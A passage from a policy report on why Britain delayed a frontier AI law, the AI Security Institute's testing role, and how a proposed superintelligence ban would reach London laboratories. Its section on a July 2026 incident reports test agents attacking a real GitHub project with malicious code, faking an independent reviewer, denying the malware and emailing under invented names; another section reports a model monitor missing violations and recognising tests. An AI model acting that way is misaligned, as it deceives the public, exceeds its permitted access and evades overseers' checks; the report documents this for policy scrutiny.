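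But a frontier bill didn't have to compete with growth. It would have applied to a few very large companies and hardly affected the hospitals and small firms that ministers wanted to use AI. Lloyd accepted in June 2026 that regulation and growth "are not a trade-off". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee goes further, arguing that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so safeguards would help growth. The bill was also already late before the growth plan existed. Kyle had promised a consultation "shortly" six months before Clifford's recommendations came out.

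Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, opposed any regulation, telling the Lords that AI was one of the few growing parts of the economy and that red tape would favour big companies with compliance departments over small rivals. That worry is reasonable for a law covering all AI but has little force against one that applied only to the biggest developers.

Copyright explains part of the delay. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and musicians, writers and publishers were furious. Peers then tried to add protections to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, but ministers argued that it was the wrong place for them, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). By adding copyright to the frontier bill, Kyle tied a fairly popular safety measure to a bitter dispute. The government dropped its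 proposal for a broad copyright exception in March 2026, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports, and could have gone back to a short safety bill. But the King's Speech two months later included neither a safety bill nor a broader AI bill.

A shortage of parliamentary time is a weak excuse, because the 2024–26 session ran for almost two years and had room for other technology laws. A consultation paper also takes up no parliamentary time.

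Changes of minister probably did some harm. Three people have had main responsibility for the policy since 2024, and when Burnham abolished the technology department he divided its work between three other departments. *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026) reported critics' warnings that legislation could stall, though supporters thought the new structure might eventually work better. Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* judged that AI policy had been split up more than any other area. But these changes don't explain the delay in the first year, when Kyle was in charge throughout and had designed the bill himself.

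### Regulating AI where people use it

Ministers' explanation is that AI should be regulated at the point of use, so the law depends on what someone does with a system. The financial and data protection regulators can act if a bank's software turns down a customer unfairly, and the medicines regulator can act on software that helps to treat patients, but nobody needs the government's permission to build the underlying model.

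Narayan seems to believe in this approach. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that AI was a significant advance but "not novel" as a method, and compared it to other general-purpose statistical tools. He was also glad that governments were talking less about long-term dangers. He said the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park had been "a very insular, elite conversation", whereas a recent summit in India had concentrated on harms people were already suffering. A minister who saw AI that way had little reason to revive Kyle's bill. He might not say the same now, after the summer's break-ins and his own remarks about extinction.

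But the approach leaves room for the bill that Labour promised. In a written answer on 19 January 2026, Narayan said the approach applied to the "vast majority" of AI systems. A few frontier models could be the exception, as they were in the manifesto.

Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who belongs to ControlAI's coalition, made the strongest criticism on 4 June, saying that the bigger risks arise while a company is developing a model. Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because of what it could do, but British law hadn't required this, and another company might choose differently. A regulator that waits for someone to use a system would also be too late to stop recursive self-improvement.

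### American influence and the fear of losing access

Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and opposed strict AI rules. The next month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration from an international AI summit in Paris. Centre Think Tank thought that Trump's return had made British ministers warier of rules that might diverge from American priorities. He can't have caused the bill's earlier delay, but he gave ministers a reason to let it continue, particularly while they were negotiating over trade and technology.

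American policy then moved towards regulation. In June 2026 Trump created a process for vetting powerful new models before release. Alexander told peers that it was compulsory, while Lord Taylor of Warwick implied that it was voluntary. Either way, a British testing law would no longer have differed much from American policy, but ministers still didn't propose one.

By December their main objection was that Britain might lose access to American models. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He warned that Britain would take a legal step and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, adds that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator.

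Britain does depend on these companies. Narayan told MPs in July that none of them was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, and that this limited "the policy space that we have". *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. The figure was 11% in the European Union, which has a law on frontier models.

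Those figures don't suggest that a testing law would cut Britain off from new models. The EU's rules are much heavier than anything Kyle proposed, and companies still released 89% of their models there without delay. Some of the difference may come from privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so companies might be more willing to skip it, but it is also a rich one. According to Constantin, Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

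Avoiding legislation does not guarantee access to advanced models either. Byrne said in July that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some of them. Narayan told MPs on 12 October, in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the government had spent weeks negotiating with the laboratories and Washington to keep AISI's pre-release access to models. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time.

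The access argument is weaker against a law that prohibited only superintelligence. Such a law would not make OpenAI hand over a model or wait for a British inspector, so the company would have less reason to withhold its ordinary products. ControlAI's draft, however, would let inspectors test any AI system on a company's premises and would expose staff in Britain to prosecution for improving precursor skills. Ministers who think a testing duty would drive companies away would almost certainly think the same of a law that carries a possible life sentence.

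The evidence suggests that the reasons for delay changed over time. Kyle was slow to start and then made his bill too broad, Trump's return made ministers more cautious, and by 2026 the people in charge preferred to regulate AI at the point of use. The hope of investment made each delay easier to accept, but it is unlikely to have caused the delays on its own.

### A step towards a ban or a substitute for one

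Since September the government has moved some way back towards legislation. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". Narayan said in an October statement that he was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect essential services against cyber attacks by AI and against loss of control.

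The government tabled an amendment to that bill on 19 October, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused. It could, for example, cover a developer whose model an energy company relied on.

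That is close to the testing duty in Kyle's original bill, but the clause depends on who uses a model rather than how capable it is. A laboratory could apparently train a model far more dangerous than today's and stay outside the clause if no essential service in Britain used it. The clause also fits badly with the view Reynolds expressed seven weeks later that compulsory testing would be counter-productive. Breese had reported in early October that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go, and the disagreement evidently continued.

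A separate frontier bill looks unlikely before the next King's Speech, which should come in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers wanted to use the G20 presidency to agree common safeguards before introducing a dedicated law at home. If they keep to that order, Britain could be waiting for other countries well into 2028, by which time a general election would be close.

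If a frontier bill did arrive, Parliament would have to define the most capable models, hire people to inspect them and decide who could order a company to stop. A later ban could use the same definitions and staff, most of which Sobel's bill would have to create from nothing. The frontier bill would also test Reynolds's prediction. If American companies kept selling their models in Britain despite the inspections, ministers would lose their best argument against going further, but a ban would become much harder to defend if the companies left.

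In this parliament, though, a frontier bill would be more likely to take the place of a ban. Ministers could say they had kept their promise and ask Labour MPs to give the new rules a chance. Governments also rarely return to a subject soon after passing a difficult law on it. Harper, whose party began work on online safety legislation, complained in June that people were still talking about it seven years later. Sobel's allies could try to amend the frontier bill, but a government worried about losing access to American models would have a strong reason to use its majority to defeat their amendments.

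Having no bill carries a different risk for ministers. The Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe warned the Lords in June that doing nothing about AI could lead to a ban, which she thinks would be "a really bad idea". She said the government had failed to act on social media, the harm was done, and people then called for a ban. Burnham's government is now preparing to ban under-16s from social media.

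## The AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

Without a frontier AI law, Britain relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers test the most powerful models with their developers' consent. Few other governments employ people who could warn ministers, based on their own experiments, that superintelligence was getting close. But AISI can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or stop a line of research.

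### A research unit in the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak founded AISI in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of informing policy and supplying technical tools for governing AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. AISI still studies the risks that matter most to the case for a ban, which are those from autonomous systems.

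Burnham moved AISI from the technology department to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). AISI is now part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside Number 10 and a taskforce on AI strategy under Lord Vallance (UK government, *AI to power change at the heart of government*). Its director is Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI.

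In 2025 AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has also committed over £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The latest Budget set aside another £500 million, but AISI's share is unclear because, according to the Prime Minister's Office, the money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told AJ Bell that AISI was the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally".

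AISI is a team of civil servants with no basis in statute and no separate legal identity, so Burnham could move it without asking Parliament. A later prime minister could shrink or close it just as easily.

### How AISI gets access to models

Eastern Eye reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta usually let AISI test their latest systems, often before release. Companies also let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so its researchers can see what a model can do without them. AISI tells developers what it finds so that they can strengthen their safeguards, but it doesn't approve or ban models.

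This cooperation has given Britain access that other countries lack. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days later. In the same article, Sunak said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But AISI can test only what companies choose to share, as ministers discovered in the autumn when they spent weeks negotiating to keep its early access.

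AISI's findings aren't binding. According to Westminster Brief, Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government was having "ongoing conversations on further policy".

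### Cyber tasks that double in length

AISI's most useful result for a ban concerns cyber attacks, one of the four precursor skills in ControlAI's draft. Its researchers give models tasks of increasing difficulty and measure each task's length by the time a human expert would need. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above that trend, according to Narayan.

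Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of eight months. If a model can handle a one-hour task, a doubling every eight months means that its successor a year later can handle a task of nearly three hours, compared with more than five hours if the doubling time is five months.

Longer exercises have produced similar results. AISI builds simulated computer networks and asks a model to carry out an attack on one, from the first break-in to the final objective. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to an AISI summary from spring 2026.

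These results show that one dangerous skill is improving quickly and that a public body can measure it, but not how close any model is to superintelligence. A simulated network may have weaker defences than a real one, and success at hacking doesn't establish that a system could neutralise the army or the police. Parliament would still have to choose the level of capability at which an improvement became a crime, because AISI's data can't determine it.

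### The agents that left the exercise

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet during tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment that compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times in total. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs.

In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real software. It found a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent planned to post the fake reviewer's endorsement a few minutes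 after its own reply so that the two wouldn't look coordinated. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names.

A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed the problem because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

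Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5's failure rate of about one in five is less alarming because the runs weren't independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI's choices made the incident more likely. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. But a few agents targeted real people even when they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately. AISI can't yet say whether or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

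Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame AISI. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the experiment was good science and approved of the decision to disclose it, but agreed that AISI should have been running purpose-built monitoring. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing live monitoring. According to Eastern Eye, it also reported itself to the cyber security centre and the data protection regulator, and suspended its tests of Mythos.

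The incident gives supporters of a ban better evidence than most, because a government body saw a model deceive people without being told to and published the details. It also weakens the case for making AISI the enforcer, because AISI took three days to notice what Mythos 5 was doing, and an inspectorate for superintelligence would have to handle more dangerous systems.

### The letter of 29 November

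Four months later de Zoete and a fellow director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page warning, which AISI published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its central judgement was that, if nothing changed, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which might do serious harm. They wrote that they believed this but remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

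They based the judgement on two trends. The first is that companies increasingly use AI to develop AI, which has brought recursive self-improvement "a lot closer in recent months". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures they cited. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much of the work could have gone ahead without people.

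The second is that safety techniques aren't keeping up. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI had tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could check transcripts for safety violations. Faisal reports that the model missed known violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Errors on that scale matter a great deal if companies rely on models to supervise other models.

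GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. ControlAI's draft would keep the tests secret from companies, but a model could still recognise one.

Press accounts of the letter mention no request for a ban or for new legal powers, but its argument supports part of Sobel's case. He says nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and the government's own specialists say nobody can reliably control the direction of existing models. Ministers can cite this uncertainty as a reason to wait for better evidence, while Sobel can reply that conclusive evidence might arrive too late to use.

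### What the bill would add to AISI's work

The draft bill would let ministers hand enforcement to a public body. AISI would be the obvious candidate, though much of the work would be new to it.

| Task in the draft bill | What AISI does now | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a system has a precursor skill | Tests models for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities | Fixed thresholds and tests that would stand up in court |
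| Inspect premises and equipment | Studies models that companies agree to share | Powers of entry and trained inspectors |
| Monitor compute suppliers and their customers | No equivalent | A register and staff to check it |
| Set precautions for developers | Recommends safeguards | Authority to impose them |
| Suspend dangerous work | Warns companies and ministers | Power to issue orders and lawyers to defend them |
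| Support talks on a treaty | Shares findings with counterparts abroad | Agreed methods for verifying compliance |

AISI is closest to ready for the first task. Its research agenda covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks and autonomous systems, and its researchers have also studied whether models can manipulate people or obtain money and computing power. But tests designed for research are awkward to use as legal thresholds. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* points out that AISI's methods aren't standardised and that institutes elsewhere use different ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the differences between British and American tests, and a defendant facing life imprisonment would object more forcefully.

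AISI could run a test several ways and publish its error rates, as forensic laboratories do. But it would struggle to keep the same test for long, because developers would train their models to pass it and new models would make it outdated. For a law to work, Parliament would probably have to set the principle and let AISI update its methods. That would give an unelected body considerable influence over who had committed a crime.

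### Whether enforcement would cost Britain its access

The main reason to expect Britain to move first is the advice AISI gives ministers. Burnham took his warning about self-improving AI to MPs the day after de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to him, and he would have found them harder to dismiss than a campaign group. AISI's staff could also help draft technical definitions, which most governments would have to get from outside. According to a written parliamentary answer, Britain chairs an international network of testing bodies whose members include the United States and the EU, so other countries might adopt its methods.

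But a ban could discourage the voluntary testing that informs that advice. At present a company that lets AISI test a model gets a free expert search for weaknesses. Under clause 8 of the draft, a finding that the model had materially improved at hacking would create a presumption that the company had taken a substantial risk of creating superintelligence, so its lawyers would tell it not to volunteer for the test.

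Compulsion would often be a poor replacement for voluntary cooperation. The draft's inspectors could enter business premises in Britain, but American companies train and keep most frontier models in the United States. A duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would reach further, since the companies want British customers. Even then, a company might hand over only the finished product, with its filters on, and offer AISI's researchers no help from its engineers.

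Parliament could reduce this risk by separating research from enforcement. A new regulator would hold the legal powers, while AISI would continue to test models by agreement, and prosecutors would be barred from using results a company had volunteered. That protection would have to be strong to persuade companies to cooperate, so ministers might learn of a dangerous model through AISI and be unable to use the evidence in court.

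AISI also makes it easier for ministers to put off legislation. In December 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing to monitor and regulate superintelligence. Narayan answered, according to Parallel Parliament, that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on the risks. When another MP suggested in May that voluntary commitments through AISI weren't enough, he again cited AISI's work in his reply. Both answers were accurate, but an evidence base doesn't restrict AI developers. Without AISI, the government would have had less to say and might have felt more pressure to legislate.

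So far AISI has probably done more to delay a ban than to bring one closer, because ministers have used it as an alternative to law for three years. The November letter could change that, because ministers will find it difficult to keep presenting AISI as the answer when its directors have told them that the available safety techniques may not be good enough.

### Requests for statutory powers

Labour once intended to give AISI a legal footing. In November 2024 Kyle said the planned frontier bill would make the companies' testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an independent body at arm's length from ministers. When an MP asked in March 2025 about giving it oversight and enforcement powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that the government wanted to legislate on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament.

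By July the government had stopped promising the bill that would have given AISI statutory powers. Asked whether it planned to grant them, Clark said that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October Baroness Lloyd gave much the same reply to a peer who asked about binding regulatory functions. Neither minister said that AISI would do the job badly or that companies would refuse to cooperate.

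A statute could also make AISI more accountable to Parliament. Liam Byrne's committee asked to meet its staff in July 2026, while gathering evidence on AI and work, and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date during a recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". An Act could require AISI to report to MPs every year and could protect its directors from ministers who disliked their findings.

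The government's current plan gives AISI more influence but no new powers. Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries and to developers that want independent evaluation. AISI is also due to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If governments agreed on common tests, British ministers could write them into a later law, and companies could no longer complain that each country measures something different.

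## Google DeepMind and other London laboratories: what a ban would touch

AISI depends on American companies for the models it tests, because Britain builds so few of its own. Even so, people in London do a substantial amount of the work a ban would affect, and the government has invested in a company that wants to build superintelligence. Supporters of a ban would be understating its effects if they argued that Britain would give up little because Google DeepMind is its only frontier laboratory and an American company owns it.

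### DeepMind's place inside Google

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its Californian AI team. The combined laboratory builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

DeepMind Technologies Limited had a turnover of £1.325 billion in 2024, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. All of it came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, which pay DeepMind to do research. DeepMind made a profit of £174 million after a tax charge of £57 million. Narayan's remark that none of the frontier companies is incorporated in Britain is true of Alphabet, but DeepMind Technologies is incorporated there.

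Other Alphabet companies employ the people who work for DeepMind, so its accounts are a poor guide to its size. The Financial Times put DeepMind's British staff at about 2,000 in 2025. Several senior researchers have left since then.

Those people work in London, but the computers that train Gemini are almost certainly elsewhere. At the end of 2024 the British company's equipment and furniture had a book value of £176,000. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, including heating for its offices. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model released in 2024, took roughly three times as much electricity for the chips alone, judging by the chip-hours Meta published. Google hasn't said which of its data centres trained the latest Gemini models, but Narayan told MPs that the frontier companies don't train in Britain.

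Control of Gemini has also mostly moved from London to America, though London is still a large research centre for Google. In August 2026, after delays to new models and a string of departures, Hassabis gave up running the laboratory to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had already moved to Mountain View in California and taken oversight of Gemini with him (Constantin 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). He answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

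### Other laboratories in London

OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023, and in February 2026 it said it would make the city its largest research base outside America. Anthropic has researchers there too. A ban would therefore affect staff at all three leading American developers, even though none trains its main models in Britain.

Ministers usually describe these companies as suppliers. In a January 2026 Lords debate (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026), Lord Leong said that "US companies are the main providers of today's frontier model capabilities" and that Britain should aim for resilience and strategic advantage rather than total self-reliance. He fairly describes who sells the models, but some of the research behind them is done in London.

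London also has start-ups whose founders left DeepMind. The largest is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver set up after leading DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Its stated mission is to create superintelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round in European history, at a valuation of $5 billion. By September it had hired six more people with the title of co-founder, four of them from DeepMind.

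The draft bill might threaten Ineffable more than DeepMind. Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience instead of copying what people have written. The draft's description of automated AI research includes AI systems that generate training data, or change their own feedback and rewards, to improve AI. A program that learns chess by playing itself would probably fall outside the offence, because its designers fix the rules and the learning method in advance. A system that chose for itself what to explore and how to learn from it would be much closer to the offence. Ineffable would have little left if it dropped that kind of research, while DeepMind could still work on Gemini, weather forecasting and biology.

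*Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Thore Graepel, who worked with Silver on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, launched another London laboratory, Metis, in October. One of its co-founders complained that the arguments existing models produce "basically can't be trusted". Metis is too new to count as a frontier developer. The start-up Recursive aims for "recursively self-improving superintelligence" and has released a small coding model that its own AI helped to build (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). It is unclear how much of that work, if any, took place in Britain.

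### Public money in a superintelligence company

The British government owns part of Ineffable. The British Business Bank, a wholly state-owned development bank, put $20 million into the April funding round and described Ineffable as an "AI superintelligence company". At a $5 billion valuation, the investment bought at most 0.4% of the company.

A second public investor, the Sovereign AI Fund, took a stake. It keeps the amount secret, but it typically invests between £1 million and £10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. If this investment was typical, the two total between £16 million and £25 million.

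That announcement describes an AI that could bring breakthroughs in science and medicine, and doesn't mention superintelligence. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the investment would help make Britain an "AI maker" as well as an "AI taker". Narayan was delighted that Silver was working in Britain, "backed by the full support of the British state". Five months later, Narayan told Labour's conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless he thinks Ineffable will fail or do the dangerous part of its work abroad.

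The sums are small enough for the Treasury to write off. The embarrassment would matter more, because ministers would be asking Parliament to outlaw the declared purpose of a company they had invested in months earlier. They could reduce the embarrassment by arguing that the bill defines superintelligence differently from Ineffable. A system that discovered new medicines but couldn't overpower the police or the army would remain legal, and Silver could keep his investors if his work didn't breach the precursor rules.

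The draft might even cover investors. Clause 38 lets a court consider "governance, approval or funding decisions" when deciding whether someone directed or materially influenced prohibited work. A shareholder with less than 1% would rarely have that much influence. A venture capital firm with a board seat might, particularly if it released money only when the company reached agreed technical goals.

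### A London team and American data centres

Suppose 20 DeepMind researchers in London want to improve the next Gemini model. They give a group of AI agents a broad goal, such as making the model better at long programming tasks. The agents propose changes to the training method, test them on small models and use the results to choose the next experiments. This work runs on chips in Iowa. Each morning the researchers read a summary, and every few weeks they send the most promising changes to colleagues in California, who build them into the main training run.

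DeepMind has already published research along these lines. In 2025 its coding agent AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. People chose the problem and wrote the test for judging solutions, but the agent devised the solutions. By November 2026 Kavukcuoglu was saying that AI models increasingly help build their successors and that this had led to Gemini's recent improvement, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

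Once ministers had listed automated AI research as an accelerant, the London team's project would very probably fall under clause 14, because the researchers deliberately let the agents choose their methods without prior approval. Kavukcuoglu says Google will keep humans overseeing the process, but reading the results the next morning wouldn't be enough to take the project outside the clause.

Under clause 38, an offence exists only if someone carries out the activity in the United Kingdom. The draft treats this condition as met if a substantial part of the activity's "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" takes place there. Because the list uses "or", the chips can be abroad. In the example, all the computation takes place in the United States, but people in London set the goal, start the agents, judge the results and decide what to pass on. A court would probably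 regard those steps as substantial, although the draft gives no threshold.

DeepMind's lawyers would try to define the activity as the whole Gemini project, of which 20 people in London are a tiny part. Prosecutors would reply that the activity is the team's own research programme, which is run almost entirely from London. The draft doesn't define the boundary, but clause 14 concerns the automated research rather than the finished model, which favours the prosecution.

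Clause 38 also covers anyone, inside or outside Britain, who "directs, controls or materially influences" work that others carry out in the United Kingdom, and a court can consider who set the technical objectives. An executive in Mountain View who told the London team to automate its research could therefore be guilty too. Britain would struggle to extradite an American for this, because the treaty between the two countries generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both. But the executive would have to avoid travelling to Britain, even to visit the London laboratory.

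Small changes to the example would produce different results.

| Arrangement | Would clause 14 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A London team directs agents on American chips | Very probably | People take many of the operational and organisational steps in Britain |
| A Californian team runs its agents in a British data centre | Probably | A substantial part of the computation takes place in Britain |
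| A London researcher occasionally advises a Californian team | Probably not | Occasional advice is unlikely to be a substantial part of the work |
| A London team approves every material stage in advance | No | The agents lack material autonomy |
| The team, agents and chips are all in California | No | The draft exempts work that people carry out wholly abroad |

The draft would do less about the chips, because its reporting and record-keeping duties cover only suppliers of compute in the United Kingdom. Ineffable, for example, gets its computing from Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). If those chips are overseas, Google could argue that it isn't supplying compute in the United Kingdom, even though the customer is in London. The home secretary might then have records for every modest British data centre but none for the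 much larger ones that London laboratories use.

### What moving would avoid

Google could escape clause 14 by moving the 20 researchers to California. From there, they could give the same agents the same goal, on the same chips in Iowa, without committing an offence in Britain. Google could then sell the improved Gemini to British customers if the model was not itself a superintelligence.

Keeping the team in London and having a manager approve each stage in advance would be cheaper than moving it. But if AI agents ran hundreds of experiments a night and a court treated each change of direction as a material stage, the approvals would slow the research badly. A company racing its competitors might then prefer to leave.

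The rules on precursor skills would put more of DeepMind's staff at risk than clause 14 would, because they also apply to researchers who never use agents. Google might therefore move most of its Gemini work abroad and leave behind only research those rules wouldn't affect, such as work on protein structures, materials and weather.

Moving would be easier for Google than for most employers, because it already has AI researchers in California, New York, Zurich and Paris, and Kavukcuoglu has shown that the head of the laboratory needn't live in London. Ineffable would find it harder, because it has only one base and its public investors backed it partly to keep it in Britain. But its work depends on a few dozen well-paid specialists and rented computers, and Silver could probably find investors who would pay for the move.

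If everyone moved abroad, the ban would do almost nothing to make superintelligence less likely, though it might delay some projects by a few months. Some researchers would refuse to go, because families, schools and visas keep people in London. Hassabis insisted on staying there when Google bought DeepMind. Researchers who stayed might take up safer work, but the leading companies have thousands of researchers elsewhere, so losing some British staff wouldn't stop them.

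Supporters of a ban can reply that the draft also requires ministers to seek a treaty, and that relocation only works while other countries allow the research. A company couldn't avoid a ban by moving to California if Congress passed Sanders and Casar's bill, or to Paris if the European Union followed. Britain could make relocation harder still by asking other countries to adopt the same territorial rule, so that a company couldn't escape by putting its managers in one country and its chips in another.

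### A maximum fine of £133 million or £30 billion

The draft caps a company's fine at £18 million or 10% of "the person's total worldwide turnover" in the business year before the offence, whichever is greater. DeepMind's maximum fine could vary by a factor of more than 200 depending on who counts as "the person".

DeepMind Technologies had a turnover of £1,325 million in 2024, the latest year for which its accounts are available, and 10% of that is about £133 million. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $403 billion, or roughly £300 billion at $1.34 to the pound, so the maximum would be £30 billion.

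| | DeepMind Technologies | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Year of accounts | 2024 | 2025 |
| Turnover | £1.325 billion | About £300 billion |
| Maximum fine, at 10% | £133 million | £30 billion |
| Extra fine for each day the offence continues | £181,000 | £41 million |

The second figure is growing quickly. Wraight (2026) reports in *GOOGL Stock Drops 10% Overnight* that Alphabet's latest quarterly revenue was $127.6 billion. A full year at that rate would raise the maximum to about £38 billion.

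A £133 million fine would matter little to Alphabet, which took in that much revenue every four hours in 2025. Business Standard reports that the company expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related work. A £30 billion fine would be a serious loss even for Alphabet, and its directors would have to weigh it against the value of the London research.

ControlAI's draft defines a person to include a "body corporate", and English law treats each company in a group as a separate one. The draft doesn't define turnover, and its clause on fines doesn't mention parent companies. On an ordinary reading, if prosecutors charged DeepMind Technologies, the court would count only that company's turnover. The draft also says "person or undertaking" in the clause on compute but only "person" in the clause on fines. In competition law an undertaking can mean a whole corporate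 group, so a court might infer that the drafters deliberately left groups out of the clause on fines.

The draft takes its formula from the Online Safety Act, which expressly allows the regulator to hold a parent company jointly liable. The 10% limit then applies to the group's revenue. ControlAI copied the percentage but left out that provision.

Prosecutors could seek the larger sum by charging an American company directly. If Google or Alphabet directed the London research, clause 38 would treat it as acting in Britain, and its own turnover would count. Prosecutors would need evidence of who gave the orders, which DeepMind's formal structure would obscure. Hassabis was not one of its two directors in 2024, and the researchers' contracts are with other companies in the group. Alphabet could also argue that its turnover shouldn't include its subsidiaries' because it is a holding company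 with few sales of its own.

Courts tend to read unclear criminal penalties in the defendant's favour, so the lower figure is more likely unless Parliament changes the text. Alphabet could reduce that figure further, because DeepMind's turnover is whatever the rest of the group agrees to pay for its research. That turnover fell by £202 million between 2023 and 2024. Parliament could fix this with one sentence basing the limit on the whole group's turnover.

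Ineffable has barely started selling anything and has little turnover, so its maximum fine would be the fixed sum of £18 million, or about 2% of what it raised in April. Its founders would worry far more about prison sentences and the confiscation of its models than about the fine.

### What DeepMind's leaders say about slowing down

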